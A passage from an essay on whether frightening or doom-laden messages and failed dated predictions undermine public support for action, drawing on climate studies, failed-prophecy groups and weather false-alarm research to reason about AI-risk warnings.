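
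One of the 11 was a message in a style that the researchers call "doom and gloom". Participants read that climate change was happening much faster than scientists had thought, and that if they were mainly worried about polar bears and rising seas, they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". The part that the researchers quote is frightening, but it does not claim that it is too late to act.

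The effect of this message depended on what the researchers measured:

| Outcome | Measure | Effect of the doom message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Agreement with four statements about climate change | No fall on average |
| Policy support | Agreement with nine policies, such as carbon taxes | No fall on average, but a fall among people with low to moderate belief in climate change |
| Sharing | Willingness to post a climate tip on social media | Up 12.1 percentage points |
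| Effort | Pages completed of a dull task, each of which planted a tree | Fewer pages |

Doom messages increased sharing more than any of the other ten interventions did, but they reduced tree planting. A researcher who measured only one of these outcomes would reach a different conclusion about whether the messages work, depending on which one they chose.

The post in the experiment said that leaving meat and dairy out of two meals a day would cut food-related emissions by 60%, and called this an easy way to fight climate change. Someone who had given up would have little reason to share it, so the rise in willingness to share it is, if anything, evidence against resignation. The evidence is weak, because sharing a post takes a few seconds and participants were only asked whether they would do it. In an article for Resilience, the researchers joke that people who feel doomed will lie on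 the couch and post catastrophic memes, and say this is "pretty much" what they found, even though the post they tested was not a catastrophic meme.

The tree-planting result looks more like resignation. To get trees planted, participants had to search pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and they could stop whenever they liked. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that people who had just read about enormous damage may have felt that planting a few trees was futile.

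However, three other interventions also reduced tree planting, including two that did not predict doom. In one of these, participants wrote a letter to a child about what they were doing to protect the planet. The other was an appeal to work together. The four interventions that reduced planting also took the longest, so people may have had less patience left for a tedious task. Some of the negative effects remained after the researchers adjusted for time, so impatience may not be the whole explanation.

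The fall in policy support occurred among people whose initial belief in climate change was below about 65 on a 100-point scale. The average was about 86, so most participants were above this range. Resignation probably doesn't explain the fall, because someone who doubts that climate change is happening is unlikely to conclude that it is too late to stop it. These participants may have thought the message was exaggerated, or resented the attempt to frighten them. The 65-point boundary is approximate because the researchers had to estimate people's initial belief with a statistical model.

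If the same pattern held for AI, doom messages would reduce support mainly among people who were not already convinced of the danger, who are the people a campaign most needs to persuade.

### Dire messages and belief in a just world

In 2011, the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer proposed a reason why frightening messages might make people more sceptical of climate change. Some people believe strongly in a just world, where people generally get what they deserve. A catastrophe that harms innocent children conflicts with this belief, and denying the catastrophe removes the conflict. A solution also removes it, because the children then need not suffer.

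The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* reports that the study's first experiment involved 97 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley. Among students who strongly believed in a just world, dire messages reduced scepticism about climate change if they offered a solution and increased it if they did not. Students whose belief was weak did not show this pattern.

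Feinberg and Willer recruited only 45 participants, all online, for the second experiment. Half unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the other half unscrambled ones such as "Often, justice will not prevail". According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, the first group was 29% more sceptical about climate change than the second.

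With about 22 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.8 standard deviations, nearly three times the average effect of fear appeals in the 2015 meta-analysis. Feinberg and Willer later doubted that their samples were big enough. *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021) called the original studies underpowered and proposed to repeat them with 6,860 people.

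Both men also worked on Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026). The team ran five replications of three highly cited messaging strategies, with 3,216 participants, and found limited evidence that the strategies persuaded anyone. This is at least a reason to be cautious about small early experiments on climate messages. The team then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of them changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points.

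Even if the just-world effect is real, it is denial rather than fatalism. It lowers the risk people expect (*p*) but not their faith in policies (*e*), so evidence that the danger is real could still persuade them.

### Fear and dread in a British survey

In *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues (2026) tried to separate fear from dread. They asked 418 UK adults to rate how strongly they felt each of ten emotions, from 0 to 100, and compared the ratings with support for nine climate policies. People who felt more fear supported the policies more, and people who felt more dread supported them less.

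The effects were small. Support ranged from 0 to 900, and scoring 10 points higher on fear was associated with about 11 more points of support, while scoring 10 points higher on dread was associated with about 14 fewer. Someone 10 points higher on both would be about 3 points lower on support. Together, the ten emotions and gender explained about 5% of the variance in policy support.

The survey also asked how people felt at that moment, not how they felt about climate change, so somebody dreading a dentist's appointment would have scored high on dread. Participants answered these questions after the ones about policy, so answering the policy questions may have affected how they felt, rather than the other way round. The survey is also not independent of the 63-country experiment, because participants had taken part in it a few minutes earlier and had each just read one of its 11 messages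 or the control text.

Chance is another possible explanation. Gradidge and colleagues tested ten emotions against three outcomes (policy support, belief in climate change and the tree-planting task) and had no hypotheses in advance. Three of the 30 tests passed the usual threshold for significance, and one or two would be expected to pass by chance alone.

The press release *Climate policy support is linked to emotions* (2026) describes dread as overwhelming fear with a sense of inevitability, and suggests that it leaves people feeling powerless. But the estimated link between helplessness and support was slightly positive, and small enough to be due to chance. If dread lowered support by making people feel powerless, we would expect helplessness to go with lower support too.

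Gradidge recommends in the release that campaigns evoke "manageable levels of fear". This advice is sensible if too much fear makes people disengage, but a survey of moods cannot show that it does, and the experiments in the 2015 meta-analysis showed no sign of this effect.

### How many people think it is too late

Few people seem to be fatalists about the climate. *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, surveyed 1,431 Canadians in August and September 2025 and found that 11–12% were "climate doomers", who believe that climate action no longer matters. *Attitudes toward climate change risk among older people* sorted people aged 50 and over in England into five groups by their answers and classed 11.1% as "risk-aware but fatalistic".

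American figures are less precise. For *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2025), researchers at Yale and George Mason University surveyed 1,040 adults in May 2025. According to a summary titled *Report on Climate and the American mind*, 60% disagreed that it was already too late to do anything about global warming. So at most 40% thought it was too late, and fewer if some had no opinion. Some of those who agreed may also have meant only that it is too late to prevent serious damage, rather than that action no longer matters.

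Pessimism is far more common than fatalism. In March 2026, 62% of Americans expected that countries would not do enough to avoid the worst effects of climate change, up nine points in four years, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). Many of these people may still think governments could succeed if they tried.

In the same survey, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans said the federal government was doing too little about the climate (Pew Research Center, 2026). If the parties are roughly equal in size, about 59% of Americans hold this view, so at least a fifth of the public must both expect failure and want the government to do more.

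These figures do not show whether fatalists support climate policy less than other people do. No recent survey seems to test this while controlling for party, which matters because the parties differ on whether the worst effects can still be avoided. YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful* reports that in a December 2025 poll, 61% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought people could still avoid them by making drastic changes. Many of the other Republicans probably did not think climate change posed a great danger.

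Opposition to climate policy could also lead people to fatalism. Someone who dislikes carbon taxes may find "it's too late anyway" a convenient reason to oppose them.

### The dispute over doomism

The climate scientist Michael Mann argues that doomism now delays action on climate change. *I have no future*, a commentary also critical of doomism, defines it as the belief that it is too late to address climate change and that apocalyptic breakdown is inevitable. According to the commentary, doomism misrepresents the science, because limiting warming can still save a great deal, and produces despair, which harms people's mental health and makes them less likely to act.

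Critics reply that few people are true fatalists and that the most alarmed people are the most active. The Canadian and English surveys support the first point. On the second, Gradidge and colleagues cite two studies in which people who were more distressed about climate change were also more involved in activism. But one of those studies also suggests that people who feel helpless or isolated may do less.

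Neither reply refutes Mann. Alarmed people who campaign are evidently not fatalists, so their activity isn't evidence of what happens to people who lose hope. Even a small group of fatalists can matter. If fatalism is the only reason half of Canada's doomers don't support a carbon tax, it lowers support for the tax by about 6 percentage points, which could decide a close vote. The replies do count against the broader claim that alarm itself makes people give up.

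The belief that doomism is common may do more harm than doomism itself. Canadians guessed that 42% of the population were doomers, more than three times the real figure. Someone who believes that nearly half their neighbours have given up may decide that a campaign is bound to fail, even if they think its policies would work. Social media could contribute to this mistake, since doomers are more common among heavy users and make up as many as 37% on Bluesky. Critics who constantly warn about the spread of doomism may also add to the problem.

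Climate damage is a matter of degree, so a person who thinks it is too late to prevent two degrees of warming still has a reason to prevent three. This is the best answer to climate fatalism, but it is harder to use for AI because human extinction either happens or does not. A campaigner can tell somebody who expects extinction that a law would make it less likely, but not that the law would make it less severe.

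### Political action after a frightening message

Climate experiments have usually measured opinions or small tasks. In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) measured behavior closer to political action. They tested 17 interventions on 31,324 US residents and gave them the chance to sign petitions, donate money and write letters to their representatives, which the researchers delivered.

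The most consistently effective intervention described successful climate campaigns and told people that taking part would make them happier. It raised an index of political advocacy by 6 percentage points and an index of public advocacy, which included joining marches and starting conversations, by 10 points. An intervention that paired frightening predictions with solutions was less effective, but it also made an argument about injustice, so fear may not have been the reason.

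The intervention that produced the most letters presented climate change as a threat to the American way of life and described protecting the environment as patriotic. It raised the odds of writing by 27%, which would take the share of people who wrote from 41% to about 47%. The experiment compared 17 ways of encouraging people. None of them told people that it was too late, so the experiment does not measure the effect of hopelessness.

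Persuading people to donate may be harder than persuading them to write letters. None of the ten messages that Voelkel and colleagues tested increased donations, but one of Goldwert's interventions did. It appealed to the purity of America's natural landscapes.

In 1983, over 80 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a frightening television drama about a nuclear war and its aftermath. The film contained no policy proposal, but people on both sides of the debate treated it as an argument for a freeze on nuclear weapons.

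Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed the same households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people had less hope of surviving a nuclear war, less desire to survive one, and less faith that their own political actions could help prevent one. Yet they were more likely than before to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially those who had watched the film.

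This fits poorly with Witte's model, in which frightened people who lose faith in their ability to avert a danger should avoid thinking about it. One explanation is that people who felt less powerful as individuals still thought a freeze would work if enough others joined in. Many of the changes also appeared among people who had not seen the film, so the public controversy about it or other events in those weeks may have had as much influence as the film.

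These intentions do not seem to have led to a movement. For *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) ran national telephone surveys before and after the film aired that evening. They also looked at how many people contacted the White House, Congress and antinuclear groups. They found no large change in views about nuclear weapons and no new wave of campaigning. The one surprise was that support for President Reagan rose. Many had expected the film to damage his arms policies.

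The two studies are compatible, because people can intend to join a campaign and never do it. From Schofield and Pavelchak's survey alone, the film would have looked like a success for the antinuclear movement, but it would have looked like a cause of resignation if they had asked only about hope and personal influence.

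## What believers do when a prophecy fails

Some millenarian groups, which expect an imminent and total transformation of the world, name the day it will happen. If nothing happens that day, researchers can see whether members give up, carry on or try harder. Researchers use the term disconfirmation for when a predicted event doesn't happen on time. It matters for any movement that asks people to act on a predicted catastrophe, because people who leave after a missed date will stop campaigning for a policy. None of the groups below was worried about AI.

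For decades, the best-known answer was that believers try harder to win converts after a prophecy fails. It comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter.

### The flood that did not come

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, near Chicago, believed that aliens sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. In 1954 she announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. A team of psychologists read about the prediction in a newspaper and joined the group with several paid observers, and all of them pretended to believe.

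According to the book, the group made little effort to recruit before the date and turned most reporters away. On 20 December, members gathered at Martin's house, having removed the metal from their clothes and practised a password for the aliens. No saucer came. Early the next morning, Martin wrote down a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Members then contacted the press themselves and announced that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve, in case the aliens were late. The psychologists concluded that the failure had strengthened members' faith and made them eager to win converts.

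Their explanation was cognitive dissonance. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, define this as the unpleasant state of having inconsistent thoughts, which people try to relieve. Someone who gave up a job because they expected a flood cannot easily get it back when no flood comes. It is less painful to find a reason why the prophecy was right after all than to accept that it was wrong, and the reason will seem more convincing if other people accept it.

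Festinger, Riecken and Schachter did not expect this to happen every time. They gave five conditions, which Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins (1983), in *When The Bombs Drop*, set out:

1. People hold the belief with deep conviction, and it affects what they do.
2. They have made commitments that they cannot easily reverse.
3. The prediction is specific enough for events to refute it.
4. There is undeniable evidence that it has failed.
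5. Believers have support from other believers.

The psychologists also applied the theory to much larger movements and implied that it could explain why the first Christians preached so energetically after the crucifixion.

### What the archives show

*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) compares the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and with UFO magazines of the time. It concludes that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew they were.

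The psychologists' claim that recruiting rose after the failure depended on it having been low before. In August, Charles Laughead sent a letter about the flood to more than fifty editors and publishers. *Roundhouse* magazine printed it in September and a second letter in October, although the psychologists wrote that apparently nobody had published the first. Martin's alien messages had been telling her since the spring to "spread the news", Lillian Laughead sent out copies of them, and the group was planning a book. In his notes from 18 December, three days before the predicted flood, Riecken mentioned "a great deal of proselytizing". According to other notes, Charles and several members worked hard to persuade five teenage visitors that they were among the 144,000 people who would be saved.

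The book also interprets similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin and another member spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot. The book counts this as part of a period of little recruiting. On 18 December, after the aliens had missed their first appointment, she lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half. The book presents this as an example of how much energy the group was now putting into winning converts.

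The observers also influenced the group. They and the authors made up about a third of it, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and told him that he was God's favourite son. When the saucers failed to arrive, Riecken mocked her first explanation and walked out. Charles followed, and when Riecken asked for help with his doubts, Charles gave a speech saying that he had "cut every bridge" and could not allow himself to doubt. Riecken then went back inside and said that his own doubts had gone. Festinger noted that Martin "brightened up fantastically" and started writing a new message, which said that God had called off the flood. So both Charles's speech and the new message, which look like textbook examples of dissonance, came just after a researcher had intervened.

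Another observer, Liz Williams, invented a dream in which a luminous man rescued her from a flood. Martin took the dream as independent confirmation of the prophecy. When a psychologist came to check on the Laugheads' children, Williams told her to stop investigating.

The new enthusiasm did not last long. On Christmas Day an observer saw "no recruitment process as such", and the group soon dissolved. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically". Within two years she told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know when a cataclysm would come. She later attracted new followers under the name Sister Thedra, and they compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, which contain no defence of the 1954 prediction or of the message that cancelled the flood. The Laugheads continued to write and speak about aliens. Kelly found no record that they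 formally recanted the prediction, but also no sign that they kept promoting it.

Kelly's case is strongest on the recruiting and the interference, because much of the evidence comes from the researchers' own notes, and weaker on what people privately believed. Martin changed her account of what she had expected when she spoke to the magazine, so her remark is not a plain admission of error and could also be a way to reduce dissonance. Charles did something similar when he suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted".

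The failed prophecy may not have destroyed the group on its own. Martin fled Chicago to avoid being put in a mental hospital, and the Laugheads were fighting accusations of insanity that threatened their custody of their children. The psychologists blamed these troubles for the end of the movement. Kelly's evidence shows that the group is not an example of lasting belief, but it doesn't establish what would have happened if the authorities had left the group alone.

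### Does the theory survive?

The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly's focus on recruiting was narrow, because Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed. Gulyas also thinks that flaws in the study weaken the concept of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly suggests.

Kelly's paper answers the first point. The psychologists thought events had disproved the Millerites' belief that Christ would return by 1844, but did not expect them to give up Christianity. By the same standard, continuing to believe in UFOs does not count as still believing in the flood Martin predicted.

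*Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) argues that scholars have reduced dissonance theory to the question of whether believers recruit after a prophecy fails. Recruiting is only one way to relieve dissonance. Believers can also explain the failure away, choose a new date, or decide that they were never quite convinced. But if doubling down and quietly quitting both count as relieving dissonance, the theory does not predict which believers will do.

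The five conditions are meant to solve this problem. *Cognitive dissonance and journalism*, a defence of the theory, stresses that Festinger and colleagues never said that belief always intensifies, or that it does so for ever. It also points to thousands of later experiments in other settings. A commenter in an online discussion, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, argues that the psychologists are a better example of the theory than Martin was, because their prediction failed and they responded by bending the evidence and winning the world over to their idea. Ordinary ambition would explain their behaviour just as well.

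The later experiments are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Vaidis and colleagues repeated one of the most popular designs in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They asked one group of students to write arguments for a policy the students were likely to oppose, such as higher tuition fees, and reminded them that they were free to refuse. They instructed a second group to write such arguments without this reminder, and a third group wrote about something neutral. According to the theory, people who freely argue against their own opinion cannot blame the instructions, so they should feel more dissonance and shift their opinion further towards what they wrote.

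The main analysis included 3,822 students. Support for the policy averaged 2.60 among those reminded that they could refuse and 2.66 among those not reminded, so freedom of choice made no detectable difference. Both averages were higher than the neutral group's 2.14, so writing the essay did seem to change people's opinions. Those who wrote against their own view also reported feeling more conflicted. Dissonance could explain the change in opinion, but thinking up arguments for a policy might make anyone like it a little more.

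Critics replied that even the students who were simply told to write had felt fairly free to refuse, so they may have felt dissonance too. Members of the replication team answer in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) that the equivalent group in nine earlier studies had felt even freer, yet those studies reported the expected effect. They agree that the failure of one design does not disprove the theory, but they show that most earlier experiments of this type had fewer than 25 people per condition, too few to measure an effect accurately.

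Even a perfect replication would be weak evidence about how believers respond to a failed prophecy, because students give up almost nothing by writing an essay about tuition fees. Other groups that prophesied an event for a specific date are better evidence.

### Other groups that named a date

| Group and date | Who left and who stayed | Recruiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Millerites, 1843–44 | Split into factions; the number who left is uncertain | Successor churches grew large over later generations |
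| Church of the True Word, around 1960 | 103 of 135 stayed in shelters for 42 days and kept their faith | None, despite opportunities |
| Jehovah's Witnesses, 1975 | The organisation survived | Fell, in a Dutch study |
| Baha'i sect in Montana, 1980 | Few left in Montana; nearly all did elsewhere | Almost stopped, then slowly resumed |
| Harold Camping's followers, 2011 | Unknown; public meetings seem to have ended | No sign of a rise |

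The Church of the True Word, a Pentecostal group, is the best example of believers keeping their faith after a prophecy failed. Its members went into fallout shelters to await a nuclear attack, and most stayed until their prophet, "Mrs. Shepard", told them to come out. They said God had been testing them and using them to warn an apathetic world. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden, who published a study of the group in 1962, expected its members to start recruiting, but the members did not. Hardyck and Braden suggested that people with strong support from fellow believers have less need to convince outsiders. They also thought ridicule might drive a group to recruit, and this group had faced little of it.

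Balch and colleagues provide a fuller record because they joined a Baha'i sect, with its leader's permission, a month before the date it had set for nuclear war, and stayed in touch with members for months afterwards. The leader, a chiropractor called Leland Jensen, predicted that the war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980. About 150 people in four states planned to take shelter. Many had moved to Montana to be near Jensen, some from almost 2,000 miles away, and others had run up large debts to build shelters.

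The sect met all five of Festinger's conditions, so conviction and recruiting should have increased, but both declined. That evening, a large group left one of the shelters to eat at a restaurant, where nobody mentioned the bombs. Jensen announced a new date of 7 May, and when that failed he suggested 22 or 23 May, but by then his followers no longer seemed to believe him. In mid-May he urged them to "Teach as you never have before!", but nobody took any of the books he had brought for them to hand out. About 80 people had attended the communal meal on the eve of the predicted war, but by late September attendance had fallen to 11.

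Most members in Montana still said they believed in Jensen, and only four had clearly defected after six months. Everyone in the Arkansas branch left, as did most believers in Colorado and Wyoming. Balch and colleagues think people left largely because members were scattered and had no plan for staying in contact. The True Word shelters had an intercom, so leaders could answer doubts at once, whereas Jensen's followers in Montana did not meet as a group for over two weeks. Balch and colleagues also contrasted Jensen's followers with Martin's, who were together in one house when her prophecy failed. That comparison is less useful if Kelly is right that Martin's group also broke up.

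The sect also shows that people can be sure a catastrophe is coming without being fatalistic about its effects. Before the date, Jensen's followers thought nuclear war was inevitable, but they also thought preparation would save lives, so they taught classes on managing shelters and printed thousands of leaflets telling the public how to survive.

After the date passed, the believers still thought war was inevitable, but many now said they would survive if God meant them to. They partly dismantled most of their private shelters. In the earlier model's terms, *p* stayed high while *e*, the share of the danger they thought preparation could remove, seems to have fallen. They were also exhausted and short of money, so fatalism may have been an excuse to stop preparing rather than the reason they stopped.

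The Jehovah's Witnesses have outlived several failed prophecies, which shows that a group can survive without recruiting harder. Richard Singelenberg's 1989 study of Dutch Witnesses, which Kelly cites, found that the failure of their expectations for 1975 harmed recruiting. Joseph Zygmunt had reported in 1970 that earlier failed dates had the same effect.

Writers often cite the Millerites as proof that a movement can grow after a failed prophecy. One large faction chose a new date in March 1844. Leaders who later formed the Jehovah's Witnesses adopted dates in 1874, 1878 and 1881, while another faction rejected date-setting and became the Seventh-day Adventist Church. *The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2012) reports that the Adventists had 16.3 million members worldwide by 2012. But almost all of that growth came from people who had never believed in the 1844 prophecy,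 so it does not show how many of the original believers stayed or whether they recruited harder in the following months.

### How literally did Camping's followers believe?

People may join such groups for the company, or say they expect the end only because their friends do. If so, we can learn little from their behaviour after the date about how people respond when a sincere belief turns out to be false. Augenblick and colleagues found a way to test, before a prophecy failed, whether its followers truly believed it.

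Harold Camping, a Christian radio host in California, taught that the Rapture would come on 21 May 2011 and that those left behind would suffer for five months until God destroyed the world. His network, Family Radio, spent tens of millions of dollars on publicity, including 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries. If he was right, believers would have no use for money after 21 May, whether they were raptured or left behind.

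In the two weeks before the date, the researchers set up a table outside Camping's Bible study and offered people a choice between $5 that day and a larger sum in four weeks. For comparison, they made the same offer to Seventh-day Adventists in San Francisco, who also expect Christ to return but do not claim to know when. The procedure was as follows:

1. Participants saw 50 possible payments, ranging from $1 to $500, and circled every amount that they would rather have in four weeks than $5 now.
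2. The researchers flipped coins to decide whether the choice would count. It had a 50% chance of counting for some participants and a 6% chance for others.
3. If it counted, they drew one of the 50 amounts at random. Participants who had circled it received a cheque for that amount, dated four weeks ahead. Everyone else received a cheque for $5 that they could cash immediately.

Participants could do no better than answer honestly, because their answers did not affect which amount the researchers drew.

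The median Adventist was willing to give up $5 now for $7 later. Nearly all of Camping's 23 followers preferred $5 now to any sum up to $500 later. The one clear exception would have waited for $200.

These choices imply a minimum level of belief. If people who expect life to go on as normal value $7 in four weeks at $5 today, they value a delayed dollar at about 71 cents and a promise of $500 at about $357. Someone who values that promise at no more than $5 must think the world has at most a 1.4% chance of carrying on, and so be at least 98.6% sure of the Rapture.

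The followers may have made these choices because they didn't trust strangers to pay them, although the Adventists evidently did. They may also have answered out of loyalty rather than belief, which would have cost some of them little. A non-believer who insisted on $5 would lose about $74 on average if the choice counted, but only about $5 if it had a 6% chance of counting. The followers answered in much the same way when the chance was 50%, which raises the average loss to about $37, but with so few people the study could have missed a difference.

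Followers may also have taken the $5 because choosing the larger sum would have felt like betraying God, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Augenblick and colleagues argue that people may choose to believe fully because they think God rewards only complete faith. In that case, the offer measures how firmly followers had committed to the prophecy rather than how likely they thought it was based on the evidence.

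The participants may also have been unrepresentative. Those who attended Camping's own Bible study were probably more committed than his average listener. About half of the people approached declined after reading the consent form. Some people refused because they thought the offer resembled gambling or because it was the Sabbath, so the strictest believers may be missing.

The believers stayed active even though they were sure the world was about to end. Most said they had spent a lot of time "spreading the word", which still seemed worthwhile to them.

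After 21 May the researchers found it extremely difficult to contact members, so they read 1,538 online forum posts from the month before and the month after. Two hours after the Rapture was predicted to begin, the moderator posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that it would happen at midnight in Jerusalem. Eight other posts soon endorsed this. When midnight passed, someone pointed out that the moderator had not accounted for daylight saving time, which might allow another hour. The revisions continued until 23 May, when Camping announced that a "spiritual judgment" had taken place.

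This looks like the dissonance that Festinger described, but the posters were trying to convince each other rather than recruit outsiders. The forum also overrepresents people who kept believing, since anyone who had stopped on 21 May had little reason to post.

### Why survival looks more common than it is

In 1985, the religious studies scholar J. Gordon Melton wrote that times of testing tend to strengthen religious groups. Lorne Dawson's 1999 review concluded that many groups survive a failed prophecy, though Dawson thought the 1956 book *When Prophecy Fails* overemphasized recruiting.

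In a separate article, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, Kelly rechecked Melton's and Dawson's examples of groups that survived a failed prophecy. Of the five that Melton cited, two had disintegrated immediately, one had lost many of its members, and Kelly could not verify the fate of another. Dawson had included a Canadian group that his own source described as defunct. Both Melton and Dawson had also counted Martin's group as a survivor.

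A group that lasts for decades publishes books and keeps archives, while one that breaks up within a month may leave only a few newspaper stories. Suppose 100 groups name a date, and 80 of them collapse when it passes. If historians learn of 8 of the groups that collapsed and 16 of the 20 that survived, two thirds of their 24 cases will be survivors, even though only one in five of all the groups survived.

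Researchers can avoid this bias by finding groups before the date arrives, as they did with Martin's, Jensen's and Camping's. Martin's group dissolved, Jensen's shrank and almost stopped recruiting, and Camping's seems to have stopped meeting in public. These are only three cases, and believers in the True Word group did remain firm, at least for a while. But none of the cases here is good evidence that a failed prophecy produces a lasting rise in recruiting.

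When a prophecy fails, believers usually seem to spend a few hours or days offering explanations and new dates, then drift away or recruit less over the following months. How much outsiders still trust people whose predictions about the Rapture or AI have failed is a separate question.

Believers are more likely to stay if their faith includes teachings beyond the prediction. Jensen's followers in Montana could fall back on a century of Baha'i teaching, and over the summer they talked less about the bombs and more about living by Baha'i principles. Martin's followers had little in common beyond an interest in UFOs and the occult, which they could pursue without her.

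## Missed dates and public trust in warnings

A believer who has given up a job for a prophecy has a strong motive to explain away its failure, but most people who read a warning in a newspaper have sacrificed nothing for it and can easily decide that it was wrong and ignore the next one. If the public reacts to warnings about AI in this way, each missed date will lower *p*, the risk of catastrophe people expect, and weaken support even for rules that never depended on the date.

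### False alarms about the weather

Weather forecasting is convenient for studying false alarms because forecasters issue many warnings and soon learn which were right. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which 354 University of Washington students played the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 simulated nights, they saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and not salting on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

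Most students also received advice from a computerised aid. Some aids recommended salt whenever the chance of freezing reached 10%, and others had higher thresholds. The temperature fell below freezing on 18 nights in every version.

| Aid recommends salt at | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Average trust (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 warnings | 0 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 | 2 | 2.63 |
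| 30% | 18 of 30 | 6 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 | 11 | 2.76 |

Students trusted the aid less when it gave more false alarms, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is less than half a standard deviation. LeClerc and Joslyn describe the effect as moderate in InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Students did not always comply more when there were fewer false alarms. They followed the 20% and 30% aids more closely than the 10% aid, but the 40% aid had no influence on them overall, perhaps because it had missed most of the freezing nights.

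Some students also saw the probability of freezing each night. This raised average trust from 2.49 to 2.74 and led to better decisions. A student who reads of a 30% chance of freezing and then sees a mild night has little reason to think the forecast was wrong. Changing the aid's threshold from 20% to 30% made no detectable difference.

Trust may be slow to recover. In an earlier experiment with a similar task, people rated their trust in accurate forecasts at an average of 2.86 out of 5 when they saw those forecasts first, but 2.36 when they saw them after a series of inaccurate ones.

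Evidence from real emergencies is mixed. People take less action over time against hazards with many false alarms, according to a briefing note by the UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) that draws partly on research on tornado warnings. Nautilus reports that an evacuation alarm in the town of Carnation has gone off by mistake so often that one resident would now wait to find out whether it was real. The mayor drives to the evacuation site each time and finds that "nobody's coming up". But research on hurricanes suggests that most people who evacuate unnecessarily will evacuate again.

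A warning can be justified even if it turns out to be a false alarm. In the salting task, the best advice at a 20% chance of freezing is to salt, even though the salt will be unnecessary four times out of five. The larger the possible loss, the more false alarms a sensible warning system will produce. If the losses from a catastrophe would be a thousand times the cost of preventing it, prevention is worthwhile at a risk of only 0.1%, and 999 in 1,000 warnings at that level of risk will be false.

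This is a problem for anyone warning about AI, because nobody can build up a record of correct predictions of human extinction. The students, by contrast, saw that the aid was right on at least seven nights, which presumably kept some of their trust.

### Dated predictions of climate catastrophe

David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University argue that climate campaigners already have this problem. According to the university's release, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), they collected 79 predictions of climate-caused apocalypse made since the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of the predicted dates had passed uneventfully. About 43% of the 79 predictions mentioned no uncertainty about the date.

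The average time until the predicted apocalypse also barely changed, from 22 years in the 11 predictions made before 2000 to 21 years in the 68 later ones. Some people chose a new date. Rode gives the example of Prince Charles, who warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" if people failed to act, then repeated the warning with a later deadline after the first had passed.

Rode and Fischbeck think that such failures can damage trust in sound science. A climate scientist may correctly predict how far the sea will rise, while somebody else predicts that the rise will submerge a city by a certain year. If the city builds a sea wall and survives, the public may conclude that the scientist was wrong too. Predictions that mentioned no uncertainty about the date also had more search results. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, so they were less visible than other forecasters.

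They advise regularly making smaller, shorter-term predictions. Rode says people who want others to believe big predictions must first show that they "can make little predictions".

The collection shows that many dated predictions failed, but Rode and Fischbeck did not measure whether these failures reduced anyone's trust. Fischbeck's comparison with the boy who cried wolf is a plausible guess about how people react. The failures are also less surprising than they look, because at least 37 of the 48 expired predictions date from after 2000 and so must have given the world no more than about 20 years. These were the boldest predictions in the collection, and their failure is weak evidence about those that set a date in 2080. Some were probably also conditional warnings, which set a deadline for action. Such a deadline can pass without visible disaster and still have been correct, if missing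 it made later damage unavoidable.

### How much credit a missed date should cost

Suppose Dana thinks two forecasters are equally likely to be right. One says there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030, and the other says there is no chance. On 1 January 2031, no catastrophe has happened.

The sceptic gave this outcome a probability of 100%, and the first forecaster gave it 90%. Dana started with 50% confidence in each. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, Dana should multiply each 50% by the probability that forecaster gave to the outcome, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. The multiplication gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the first forecaster and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the sceptic, so Dana's confidence in the first forecaster should fall to 0.45 ÷ 0.95, or about 47%.

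The fall is much larger for a bolder forecast:

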